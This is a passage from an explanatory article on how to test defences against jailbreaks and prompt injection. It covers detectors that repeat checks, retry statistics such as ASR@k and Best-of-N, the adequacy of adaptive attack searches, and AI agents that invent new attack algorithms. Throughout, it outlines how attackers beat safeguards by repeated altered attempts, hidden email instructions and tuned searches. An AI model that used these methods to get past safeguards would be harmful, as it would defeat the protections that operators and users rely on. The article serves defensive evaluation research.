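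The number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of copies. Two copies make one pair, eight make 28, and 32 make 496. When Zhang and colleagues went from 2 to 32 copies, the TPR on text rose from 66.25% to 100%. For most versions, accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector classified correctly, peaked at 6 to 14 copies and then fell as false alarms increased. In one false alarm, most copies of a question about Antarctica's location produced nearly the same answer, but with enough copies, one response was worded so differently that it crossed the threshold.

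They recommend eight copies, or four to six when resources are tight. But they chose the threshold for eight copies, and a higher threshold might have suited 32. The ablation (a test that varies one part of a design at a time) therefore doesn't show that 32 copies would be worse at the same false positive rate.

The same problem affects the comparison of combination rules. When SmoothLLM's vote and a search for refusal phrases replaced JailGuard's rule on the same altered copies, the TPR fell from 86.1% to 41.8%, but the FPR also fell, from 13.8% to about 4.8% (calculated from the reported accuracy and precision). Some of JailGuard's advantage therefore came from accepting more false alarms.

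Zhang and colleagues also retested SmoothLLM as a detector with 2 to 32 copies, and its TPR never exceeded 55.25%. Their test set included many prompt injections, which make a model do the wrong task without producing anything it would normally refuse. A detector that relies on refusals will miss most of these attacks in every copy.

With eight copies processed together, JailGuard took one to two seconds per prompt and cost about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices. On an image model it needed 25.2% more memory. Its adaptive test was narrow because the attacker only tried to mislead the step that decides which sentences to alter most. This reduced the TPR by up to six percentage points, from 90% to 84%. A stronger test would look for attacks that work on all the copies and produce similar responses.

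### Loops that clean and recheck

Other defences alter the input to remove the attack. *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes SIC, which cleans text before an agent reads it. SIC first adds dummy instructions to the text. A language model then rewrites the text to remove all instructions, and the system checks whether the dummies and any other instructions are gone. If instructions remain after a maximum number of passes, the agent halts.

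Raising the maximum number of rounds in a loop like this can strengthen or weaken the defence. Each extra round is another chance to remove the attack, but if the loop stops as soon as a check finds the text clean, it is also another chance for the check to miss the attack. Suppose the rewriting never works and each check independently misses the attack 5% of the time. The attack then gets through 5% of the time with one round and 14.3% with three, because the agent halts only if all three checks flag the text.

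Walter and colleagues tried one, two and three rewriting passes. Extra passes generally made the agent worse at its ordinary tasks, although on one of the two models they slightly improved its work under attack. Walter and colleagues therefore chose one pass as the default. The comparison used a static attack that one pass already stopped completely, so it couldn't have shown any security benefit from a second or third.

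A separate setting splits the rewritten text into chunks and checks each one. An attack designed to fool the check succeeded in 99% of synthetic cases when the check read the whole text, and in 35% when it read two or three chunks. More chunks also caused more false alarms, as the any-flag formula predicts. With R rewriting passes and k chunks, SIC needs R + 1 + k model calls for text that it accepts, so with three chunks, one pass takes five calls and three passes take seven.

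Walter and colleagues then attacked SIC with the evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues had used, giving the attacker full knowledge of the system. The attack success rate was 15% against SIC, compared with 49% against PIGuard and 75% with no defence. Successful attacks on SIC took a median of 126 queries, about twice as many as without a defence.

That is a good result by the standards of these retests, but many of the attacks that still succeeded were not phrased as instructions, so neither the rewriter nor the check detected them. More passes searching for instructions would probably miss them too.

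### Checks during an agent's run

An agent reads new text at almost every step, and a defence may check each piece once. Each check covers a different input, so one check can't make up for a miss by another. If an attacker can plant malicious text at every step, the defence has to catch it every time.

*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) gives the probability of at least one failure in N steps as 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, where ε is the chance of failure at each step. A defence that is 95% effective per step has a 51% chance of failing at least once in 14 steps. Checking each text in two independent passes, and blocking it if either pass flags it, would reduce ε from 5% to 0.25% and the chance of failure over 14 steps to 3.4%. If both passes always miss the same attacks, that chance stays at 51%.

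The second pass also adds false alarms. With an FPR of 1% per pass and independent errors, it would raise the share of harmless 14-step tasks with at least one false alarm from 13.1% to 24.5%.

The formula also assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If the same attack either fools the check at every step or never does, repeating the attack doesn't increase the risk. An attacker who can choose which attack to plant will choose one that fools the check.

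*Safety Does Not Compose* also points out that agents usually reset their safety checks between runs, while anything an attacker has planted in the agent's memory or files can persist. Its proposed defence, LoopHarness, carries evidence of an attack from one run to the next, but not mere uncertainty, because that would make the system increasingly likely to treat ordinary work as an attack. A test that wipes the agent's memory after every run can't measure the persistent attack or the defence against it.

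Checking everything at every step takes a lot of computation, so some designs act only when something looks wrong. *CausalArmor* (2026) examines the action that an agent proposes and looks for signs that untrusted text is driving it. If it finds them, a language model cleans the suspicious passages. The system also hides the agent's earlier reasoning, which may already reflect the planted instruction. The number of cleaning passes therefore depends on what the agent tries to do and on the detector's threshold, so a tester can't simply set it in advance.

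### Checks every so many queries

An attacker can also spread an attack over a long conversation. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGuard, a defence that aims to stop users from extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions this way. AdvGuard scores each query separately and blocks any that score above 0.8. It also links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. Once a linked group reaches 30 queries, AdvGuard checks the whole group after every ten further queries. If the group is unusually large and closely linked, and a small neural network classifies it as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

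The iteration setting is the interval between group checks. Nayan and colleagues found that checking every 5 queries made the results noisier and caused more misses. Intervals of 10 and 20 queries both gave nearly perfect results, and they chose 10 because it detects attacks earlier. Longer intervals delayed detection and led to more missed attacks. They also tried starting the checks when a group had only 10 queries, but detection was unstable until groups reached about 30 queries.

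Under these settings, only the single-query detector checks an attacker's first 30 linked queries, and up to ten more may pass before the next group check. The single-query detector caught 69% of attack queries in one ablation, although it caught at least 95% in tests on other collections. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions may escape detection, and they exclude attackers who coordinate several accounts.

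Group checks raised the TPR in that ablation from 69% to 100%, and the reported FPR on one set of real conversations fell from 18.3% to 3.18%. The drop in FPR is odd because the single-query detector in the full design can block a query before any group check runs, so adding group checks can't undo its false alarms. The figures make sense only if the group verdict replaced the single-query verdict in the ablation, in which case they don't measure how the two verdicts perform together.

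AdvGuard took 33 milliseconds per query on average and 99 milliseconds for the slowest 1%. It handled 21.9 queries a second, compared with 35 to 39 for two detectors that ignore the conversation's history.

Nayan and colleagues also tested two published attacks that adapt their queries to the chatbot's answers and refusals. Without a defence, the attacks recovered the exact hidden instructions in 73% to 95% of cases, depending on the attack and model. With AdvGuard, they succeeded in at most 1%. Adapting to refusals is different from planning around the schedule of checks, so a worst-case test would also include an attacker who knows about the 30-query minimum and the ten-query interval.

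### Which count should a test use?

To measure how well a deployed defence works, testers should use the operator's number of passes, combination rule and threshold, because the ASR at any other setting is that of a different defence. A paper that claims to have broken the defence in general should use the strictest usable setting. To find it, testers should try several pass counts, each with its own threshold and its own adapted attack, exclude any that are too slow or expensive, and report the one with the lowest ASR.

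That may not be the highest count, because a third copy can weaken SmoothLLM, and more frequent checks made AdvGuard miss more attacks. Testing at the highest number the software allows could therefore make a defence look worse than it would at a lower number, or make it look better by using a setting that is impractical to run.

The attack also has to target the combined verdict rather than a single pass. If the passes are randomised, the tester should rerun the finished attack with fresh random choices, because an input that happened to evade detection during the search may not do so reliably.

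For agents and conversations, the length of the test matters as much as the number of passes. A tester should let an agent run for as many steps as it would in real use and count the attack as successful if it works at any step. If the defence checks at intervals, the tester should let the attack begin just after a check, when it has the most time before the next one.

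## What happens when the attacker can try again?

An attacker can repeat attempts just as a defender can repeat checks, and the attacker often needs only one success. If a defence holds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it holds through N attempts with probability pᴺ. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − pᴺ.

A detector that misses 5.8% of attacks catches the other 94.2%. The chance that it catches all of 20 attempts is 0.942²⁰, or about 30%, so the chance that it misses at least one is about 70%.

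| Miss rate per attempt | At least one miss in 20 | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 70% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

If a detector's miss rate falls to a tenth, an attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of getting through. An attacker with unlimited attempts will still get through eventually.

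The formula applies only if something varies between attempts, either the system's response or the attacker's input.

### Resubmitting the same input

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argued that adding randomness to a defence can make it easier to attack, although some designers add it to make attacks harder. Their attacker submits the same image to a classifier repeatedly until the classifier mislabels it. The attacker needs no search method and sees only the label. Lucas and colleagues call this weakness the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in.

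Suppose a classifier adds random noise to each image before labelling it, and labels a particular image correctly with probability p. A deterministic version draws the noise once and reuses it every time. On the first submission the two versions are equally accurate on average, because the fixed noise was also a random draw. If the attacker submits the image N times, the probability that every label is correct is pᴺ for the random version but still p for the fixed version, which repeats its first answer.

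With 100 images and p = 90% for each, both versions mislabel about 10 images in the first round. After ten rounds, the random version has mislabelled about 65 of them at least once, while the fixed version has mislabelled the same 10 each time. The fixed version does better on average across images, but it fails immediately on those 10, whereas the random version might have labelled any one of them correctly for several rounds.

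Lucas and colleagues tested this on *randomised smoothing*, which labels an image by a majority vote over n noisy copies. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, shuffled the results into groups of n, and took the majority in each group to estimate the chance that a fresh vote would be wrong. For the fixed version, they took one vote per image.

As the number of submissions grew, the random version's accuracy fell below the fixed version's at every vote size n tested, including the n = 100 that the defence's designers had used. Larger votes vary less from one submission to the next, but they didn't close the gap.

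Fixing the noise might also make a defence easier to beat by search, so Lucas and colleagues ran gradient-following attacks on three defences, each with fixed and with random noise. Smoothing was equally robust either way once about five copies voted. A second defence also showed almost no difference. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise along with any attack. Under attack, it labelled 67% of images correctly with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns, and 88% with fully random noise. Three alternating patterns did as well as full randomness.

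Lucas and colleagues fairly conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning, since the fixed version keeps about three-quarters of it. But the fixed version, at 67%, also did worst by 21 percentage points. These figures come from a search for a working image, and nobody resubmitted the images it produced. If every image had the same 88% chance of surviving each submission, the random version's robustness would fall below 67% on the fourth (0.88⁴ is 60%), but if the same 88% of images survived every time, it would stay at 88%.

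The case for fixed noise is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that submissions take little effort and carry no risk, and that the attacker doesn't change the input. A fixed defence's blind spots don't change, so an attacker who finds one can use it every time and share it with others. Fixing the noise also voids the certificate that randomised smoothing provides, because the attacker then only has to beat one known set of noise patterns. Lucas and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that randomness helps against attackers who search by querying.

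### Counting success within k attempts

*ASR within k attempts*, often written ASR@k, is the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once in k attempts. Ordinary ASR is the case k = 1.

A tester doesn't need a separate experiment for each k. If M attempts at a goal produced s successes, the chance that k of them picked at random include at least one success is

1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k),

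where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from M. The tester then averages the result over goals. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the chance of success within five is 44.7%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) also reports the expected position of the first success, (M + 1)/(s + 1), which is 7 in this example.

*Depth, Not Breadth* warns that the result describes a real attacker only if the attempts differ from one another. The paper recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. In its own main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

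Mistakes by the judge also build up over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 failed attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), testers sent unchanged requests many times. The ASR was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model evaluated the answers, and 42% by the testers' own informal reading. A high ASR at a large k may therefore be due more to the judge's errors than to weakness in the defence.

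### How fast success grows

The best-known attack by repetition is Best-of-N, which needs only the model's output. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues tested 159 forbidden requests. For each one, they sent a model up to 10,000 randomly altered versions and stopped at the first success. They reviewed every apparent success by hand to guard against judge errors.

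Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. The attack success rate rose to 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, the rate reached 89% within 10,000 attempts, and a run of 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded half the time.

In these experiments, on models that developers have long since replaced, attackers gained much more from altering the request than from repeating it unchanged. Within 500 attempts, altering it gave an ASR 3.5 to 22 times as high, depending on the model. With the randomness in the model's answers turned off, repeating an unchanged request barely helped, which is roughly what Lucas and colleagues' argument implies. A prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. If every such prompt had exactly that chance on each try, at least one of ten resubmissions would succeed 89% of the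 time.

Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the growth in ASR, −log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ, where N is the number of attempts and a and b depend on the model. They predicted the ASR on text requests at 10,000 attempts from only the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law.

Under either account, success grows much more slowly than 1 − pᴺ. If all 159 requests had been equally difficult, an ASR of 41% within 100 attempts would have meant almost 100% within 10,000. In fact, 22% of the requests still failed against Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 10,000 attempts. Some requests succeed almost at once and others hardly ever do, so the average success rate rises quickly at first and then slowly.

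Tests of software agents show the same pattern. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes a test of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used planted instructions for five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's files. The average ASR rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% within 25 attempts, using the same attacks each time.

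More recent figures come mostly from Anthropic, which publishes a "system card" on the testing of each new model. VentureBeat compared four developers' documents from around spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how ASR rose with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results at three values of k for one of Anthropic's older models. VentureBeat gives rates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The last column of the table shows what each ASR would have been if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success.

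| Model tested | ASR, one attempt | k | ASR within k | ASR within k, if equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | 80% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

Opus 4.5's attack success rate is close to the formula's prediction at ten attempts and far below it at 100. Differences in difficulty between scenarios would produce the same gap even if no attempt affected the next. A tester therefore has to measure ASR@k rather than calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

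Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports much lower rates on attacks taken from public competitions. Fable 5.1's ASR was 0.1% on one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. Among other developers' models, the most robust had an ASR of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. These attacks were static, however, and the system card reports substantially different results with a trained attacker.

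In that stress test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios it had already trained on. Anthropic ran each model with and without "probes", detectors that look for planted instructions in the text an agent receives. All three models in the table used extended reasoning.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
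|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped four-fifths of the attempts on Opus 5 that would otherwise have succeeded, but at least one attempt still got through in every scenario that was vulnerable without them. The share of attempts stopped matters to an operator whose attackers get one try, while the share of scenarios protected matters when attackers get 200.

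Anthropic calls this attacker "highly permissive" because real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact target. The results in the Fable 5.1 row are also for a combined system. When a filter detects material about cyberattacks, an older model answers instead, and every successful attack without probes was on that older model.

### Does every blocking defence fail eventually?

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, extend the argument about repeated attempts to a general model of "detect-and-block" defences. The attacker's software generates prompts, sends them to the defended system and uses a judge model to pick out responses that look like successes. The attacker then checks a few of those by hand.

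Let m be the share of harmful responses that the detector misses, and j the share of real successes that the attacker's judge overlooks. In the worst case for the defender, every prompt would have worked without the defence. With independent attempts, the attack success rate is then

ASR ≈ 1 − (1 − m(1 − j))ᴺ,

which approaches 100% as N grows, provided that m is above zero and j is below 100%. For example, if m is 5% and j is 10%, each attempt has a 4.5% chance, and 50 attempts succeed 90% of the time.

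The derivation assumes that the attacker's judge always recognises a refusal, and that the judge's errors and the detector's errors are independent for a given type of response. The attempts needn't be independent, as long as the chance of success on the next attempt, after any run of failures, never drops below some fixed ε > 0. The probability of N failures in a row is then at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which shrinks to zero as N grows.

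The result depends heavily on that floor. Suppose the defender learns from each attempt, and the attacker's chance of success is 1/4 on the first, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. The chance never reaches zero, but the probability of ever succeeding is only 50%. An average miss rate above zero doesn't guarantee a floor either. A detector can miss 5% of attacks overall and still catch every version of a particular request that the attacker can find.

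In simulations with 100 attempts, the model's upper limit on the attack success rate (ASR) was often near 100%. Soosahabi and Namsani also ran three published attacks on 50 harmful requests, with a safety classifier blocking the responses. The verified ASR was only 6% to 20%. The attacks were limited to 50 rounds, or 20 for one of them, and they stopped as soon as their own judge classified a response as a success. For one attack, more than half of those classifications were wrong, so it often stopped early without having succeeded. A more careful attacker would probably have done better, but the experiment doesn't show an ASR approaching 100%.

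Their proposed remedy exploits the same weakness in the judge. When the detector flags something, the system replies with harmless text that looks cooperative instead of refusing. This lowered the verified ASR to between zero and 2%. But the attack just mentioned stopped after fewer than seven rounds on average because the judge mistook the harmless text for success, so an attacker who kept going would have had more than 40 rounds left. The trick also fails when the attacker can easily check the result, for instance by trying a stolen key. Harmless users whom the detector flags by mistake would get a misleading answer instead of a refusal, and Soosahabi and Namsani did not study how that affects them.

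### Making attempts costly

Operators can also limit the number of attempts. The sources that recommend testing with repeated attempts all assume or specify that retrying costs the attacker little. Lucas and colleagues assume that querying is "cheap and not risky", and CAISI recommends multiple attempts for applications where an attacker can repeat them without significant cost. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection.

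A ban limits retries because each failure brings the attacker closer to losing access. If the operator uses the detector that misses 5.8% of attacks and closes an account after its third flag, the attacker succeeds before the ban 16.4% of the time (1 − 0.942³), compared with 70% for 20 unrestricted attempts. With four accounts, however, the attacker gets at least 12 attempts and a slightly better than even chance of success. The ban's protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get new accounts, which the operator can make harder by requiring a payment card or proof of identity.

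False alarms can also get harmless users banned. At an FPR of 1%, a harmless user collects a third flag after about 300 messages on average. If flags expire after a day, a user who sends 20 messages a day has about a 0.1% chance of a ban each day. On a service with a million such users, that is about 1,000 wrongful bans a day. People whose ordinary work looks suspicious, such as security researchers, would face a much higher risk.

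A rate limit delays the attacker without closing the account. Against a detector that misses 0.1% of attacks, an attacker needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of success, which takes about 70 days at ten a day. The delay is most useful if someone uses it to read the flagged messages and fix the weakness, because the attacker's chance per attempt then falls over time and the floor in Soosahabi and Namsani's model no longer applies. Monitoring across queries, as in AdvGuard and TwinGate, can have a similar effect by making later attempts depend on earlier ones.

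None of these measures slows an attacker who tests attacks privately on a copy of the detector. In a prompt injection, the attacker may also have no account to ban. In Anthropic's example, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes, and each assistant that summarises it gives the attacker another attempt. If each assistant has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The mail provider is better placed than the AI operator to notice a thousand copies of the same message.

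Attackers can also share what they learn. Dziemian (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, an average of about 21,000 per model. At least one attack succeeded against every model. A limit of 20 attempts per person would still have allowed this group 9,280 attempts. A new participant may also bring a better method, which raises the chance that each attempt succeeds. Willison (2026) makes this point about an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, and advises against using such a system where one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

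A tester should therefore set k according to the limits the operator actually enforces, and run the test with those limits on. If the operator bans an account after three flags, the tester should report how many accounts and attempts the attack used. If the operator has no such limit, a single-attempt ASR measures success only for an attacker who gives up after one failure.

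## How hard must an attack search before its failure counts as evidence?

A search may fail because it was too weak, so testers have to show that it could have found a working attack, if one existed, before they count its failure as evidence for the defence.

### Too few steps or the wrong target

Chen and colleagues measured how much each part of a search matters. They attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, behind a filter that rejects improbable text. The attacker had full access and searched over wordings for each of 50 harmful requests. They ran every version of the search three times with different random seeds.

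| Version of the search | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 steps | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| 100 steps | 90% | 88% | 86% | 88.0% |
| 100 steps, aimed at the model without its filter | 2% | 0% | 22% | 8.0% |
| 100 steps, with a mismatch between the text searched and the text the model reads | 16% | 4% | 8% | 9.3% |
| 100 steps, guided by gradients | 42% | 82% | 4% | 42.7% |
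| 100 steps, starting afresh for each request | 46% | 32% | 30% | 36.0% |

A search that stops early produces an unfinished attack. A tester who stopped at 100 steps would have concluded that the defended model resisted 12% of the requests, but a longer search succeeded on almost all of those.

Aiming at the wrong target distorted the result far more. The search that ignored the filter looked for text that would make the bare model comply, whether or not the filter would accept it, and this made the defended model look 92% robust. Extra steps probably wouldn't have helped much, because the search got no feedback on which inputs the filter rejected.

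The three runs also differ a lot, so a tester who ran the gradient version only once could have reported an attack success rate of 4% or 82%, depending on the seed.

The step counts in the table also understate the effort in every row but the last, because each search started from the result of the previous one. By the fiftieth request, a 100-step search was building on as many as 4,900 earlier steps.

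The success rates may be somewhat too high. The paper's main results count any response without a refusal phrase as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored this way, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model judged the answers. In many of the apparent successes, the attacked model had only translated the request back into English. If the ablation used the same rule, the differences between its rows are more reliable than the 99.3% success rate.

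A tester who picks from ready-made attacks can also go wrong by choosing the one that works best on the undefended model. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) compared nine fixed attacks on 100 harmful requests, with and without a defence that steers the model away from risky ways of starting its answer. The strongest attack on the undefended model was not always the strongest once the defence had reacted.

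### Has the search levelled off?

The simplest check is to plot the attack success rate (ASR) against the number of steps. If the curve is still rising at the last step, a longer search would probably have found more. Testers can also double the number of steps and see whether the ASR changes. With 50 requests, one extra success raises the ASR by two percentage points, so a slow rise in a test this small could be due to chance.

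Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, advised at least 1,000 steps as a safe starting point for attacks on image classifiers. Carlini had always seen the search level off by then on one standard set of small photographs, at the usual limit on alterations. Carlini has since replaced this advice with a longer guide. The number also doesn't apply to language models, because one step in an image attack is usually a single gradient calculation, while one step in the search by Chen and colleagues examined up to 512 candidate inputs.

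A flat curve shows only that this particular search has stopped improving. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 attacks on language models the same number of calls to the target. One attack succeeded on 98.0% of requests to a Llama model, but on one of OpenAI's open-weight models its curve stayed flat at zero, even with 100 calls per request. A different attack succeeded on 97.0% of the same requests to that OpenAI model and needed 7.1 calls on average.

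A curve can also stay flat for a long time and then rise. In one of the 2026 retests, the strongest model-based defences held for about 250 rounds before they leaked the protected information. Testers should therefore try several kinds of search, and run at least one well past the point where it seems to have stopped making progress.

### Does the attack work when the limits are lifted?

Carlini recommended removing the limit on how far the attacker may alter an image. The attacker can then turn the image into a picture of something else, so an attack that still fails has a bug.

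Letting the attacker change everything is not a useful check for text, because the attacker can get past any detector with a harmless sentence that doesn't achieve the goal. The closest alternative is to switch off the defence and run the same search. The standard AgentDojo attack failed this check on GPT-5 Mini, where it never succeeded even without a defence. The search by Chen and colleagues passed, because none of the three small models they tested refused any of the 50 requests when undefended.

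They then ran the full search against four defences that don't use randomness. No requests were refused in 11 of the 12 combinations of defence and model, and 2% were refused in the twelfth. The same search did much worse against defences that alter the input at random. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to the search.

A tester can also raise a detector's threshold gradually. The ASR of a properly repeated search should then rise towards the undefended model's rate. If the ASR stays low even when the detector flags almost nothing, something other than the detector is stopping the attack.

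Random search is another useful comparison for a directed search. Carlini suggested trying a few hundred thousand random samples on about a hundred images. If random search finds a working attack that the directed search missed, the directed search needs fixing.

An adaptive attack should also do at least as well as a static one, but the adaptive attack on Progent did worse. Comparing the two is most informative goal by goal, because if only the static attack reached a goal, a working attack existed and the adaptive search didn't find it.

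### Planting a weakness

These checks look for signs of a bad search. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) tests the search directly by running it against a defence known to be weak.

Zimmermann and colleagues start with a test image and a limit on how much an attack may alter it. They make some copies with small alterations and others altered right up to the limit, then retrain only the last layer of the defended classifier to give the two groups different labels. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is a working attack on the modified classifier. They then run the defence designer's original attack on this classifier. The attack passes if it finds a working input for at least 95% of the test images.

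Defences with a detector need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted attacks are images that the detector lets through. But the detector may rarely flag anything in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. The inverted version therefore plants images that the detector flags, and the attack has to find one. An attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

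Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published image defences, and the original attacks failed it for 11 of them. Nobody had yet broken two of those 11:

- **A classifier with a reported accuracy of 60.15% under attack.** The original attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had a mistake that changed the classifier's behaviour during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed it and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted weakness, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell to 1% or less.
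- **A detector with a reported robustness of 99%.** The original attack ignored the detector and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced the defence's robustness to below 12%.

An evaluation can pass the test and still be flawed, as two did. In one, the attack worked but the evaluation gave it the wrong labels to steer away from, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the hardest possible version of the test, easing it until the attack succeeds, and then checking that random search does much worse.

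An attack that fails the test doesn't prove that the defence is strong or weak either. For four of the defences, the later attacks that broke them also failed the test. Those attacks were good enough to beat a weak defence, but better ones probably exist.

The published version needs a classifier with a simple last layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues expect designers of other defences to write their own versions. For a text detector, a tester could retrain a copy to ignore one narrow class of attacks and see whether the search finds an attack in that class.

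### Scoring by the worst of several attacks

A search that works well against one defence may work less well against another. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests image detectors by attacking each image in several ways and discarding any altered copies that don't fool the classifier. The detector gets credit for an image only if it flags all the remaining copies.

The table shows results for three detectors on small colour photographs. The four attacks differ only in the objective they optimise. Each AUROC is an average over several limits on how much an attack may alter the photograph.

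| Detector looks for | AUROC, easiest attack | AUROC, hardest attack | AUROC, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual image statistics | 0.678 | 0.671 | 0.629 |
| Unusual patterns inside the classifier | 0.889 | 0.691 | 0.508 |
| Changed verdicts when the image is simplified | 0.929 | 0.735 | 0.754 |

The second detector did much better than chance against each attack, but performed close to chance when it had to catch all four on the same image. It missed different images under different attacks, so the misses added up.

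The third detector did well against three of the attacks and badly against the fourth. To catch 95% of the attacked images, it would have flagged about 25% of harmless images against any of those three, but 65% against the full set. (Its combined AUROC is slightly higher than its worst single one because discarding unsuccessful copies leaves a different set of images in each test.)

Adding attacks can only make it harder for a detector to get credit for a given image, so MEAD scores are comparable only if the attacks are the same. The attackers also didn't know about the detector, so the attacks were static and the results are still too favourable to the detectors. Granese and colleagues planned to add attackers with full knowledge later.

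### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020, researchers who tested image classifiers had a standard tool, AutoAttack, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein. It runs four fixed attacks, none of which requires tuning by hand, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two follow gradients towards different objectives, the third looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the fourth tries random changes and needs only the classifier's scores.

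RobustBench, a public leaderboard, used AutoAttack to compare classifiers on the same images, with the same limits on how much the images could be altered. Designers could no longer get a good score just by choosing a weak attack or stopping it early. Granese and colleagues knew of no equivalent benchmark for detectors in 2022.

AutoAttack's four attacks were chosen without knowledge of the defence being tested, so a classifier can disrupt all four by accident and still be easy to fool. Carlini illustrates the problem with a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. If the only known attack shifts the letters back by 13, a cipher that shifts them by 14 defeats it without being any more secure.

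Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), measured how much the fixed suite AutoAttack misses. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, has a library of attack algorithms, objectives and ways to simplify a defended network. It tries combinations of these on a small sample of images, then retests the best on larger samples. They ran it on 24 defences, including some of the top models on RobustBench. For ten of the defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more working attacks than AutoAttack. For the other 14, it did about as well, usually in half the time.

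AutoAttack is a good minimum test for image classifier defences. Failing it shows that a defence is weak, but one that passes still needs to be tested against an attack designed for it.

### Algorithms, people and AI agents

People used to have to design that attack themselves. Yao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that finding truly new attacks was "out of reach for fully automated techniques". In the 2025 retest of language-model defences, people as a group still beat automated search. AI agents were also weak at this work in 2025. On AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark from that year of 75 image defences, the best agent succeeded on 21% of the defences from real research and 75% of those in the style of security contests.

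Agents have since improved a lot. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents 33 published attack algorithms, their past results and a program that scored each new algorithm using a fixed amount of computing. The agents wrote a new algorithm to search for attacks, tested it, read the results and tried again, usually for about 100 rounds.

Against an open-weight safety filter from OpenAI, the best attack algorithm developed by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 80% of 40 new requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with 47.5% for the best published algorithm. The agents also developed algorithms on small, unrelated models. The best of these made the larger version of MetaSecAlign obey a planted instruction in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm, even after automated tuning. All of these attacks needed full access to the target.

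*Claudini* concludes that a defence should survive this kind of automated attack before anyone believes claims about its robustness. That seems a reasonable minimum, since the tester no longer needs to be an expert on each defence. But the agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, and did much worse when they started with only one published algorithm. A defence that blocks every known type of attack could survive their attacks and still have an unusual weakness.

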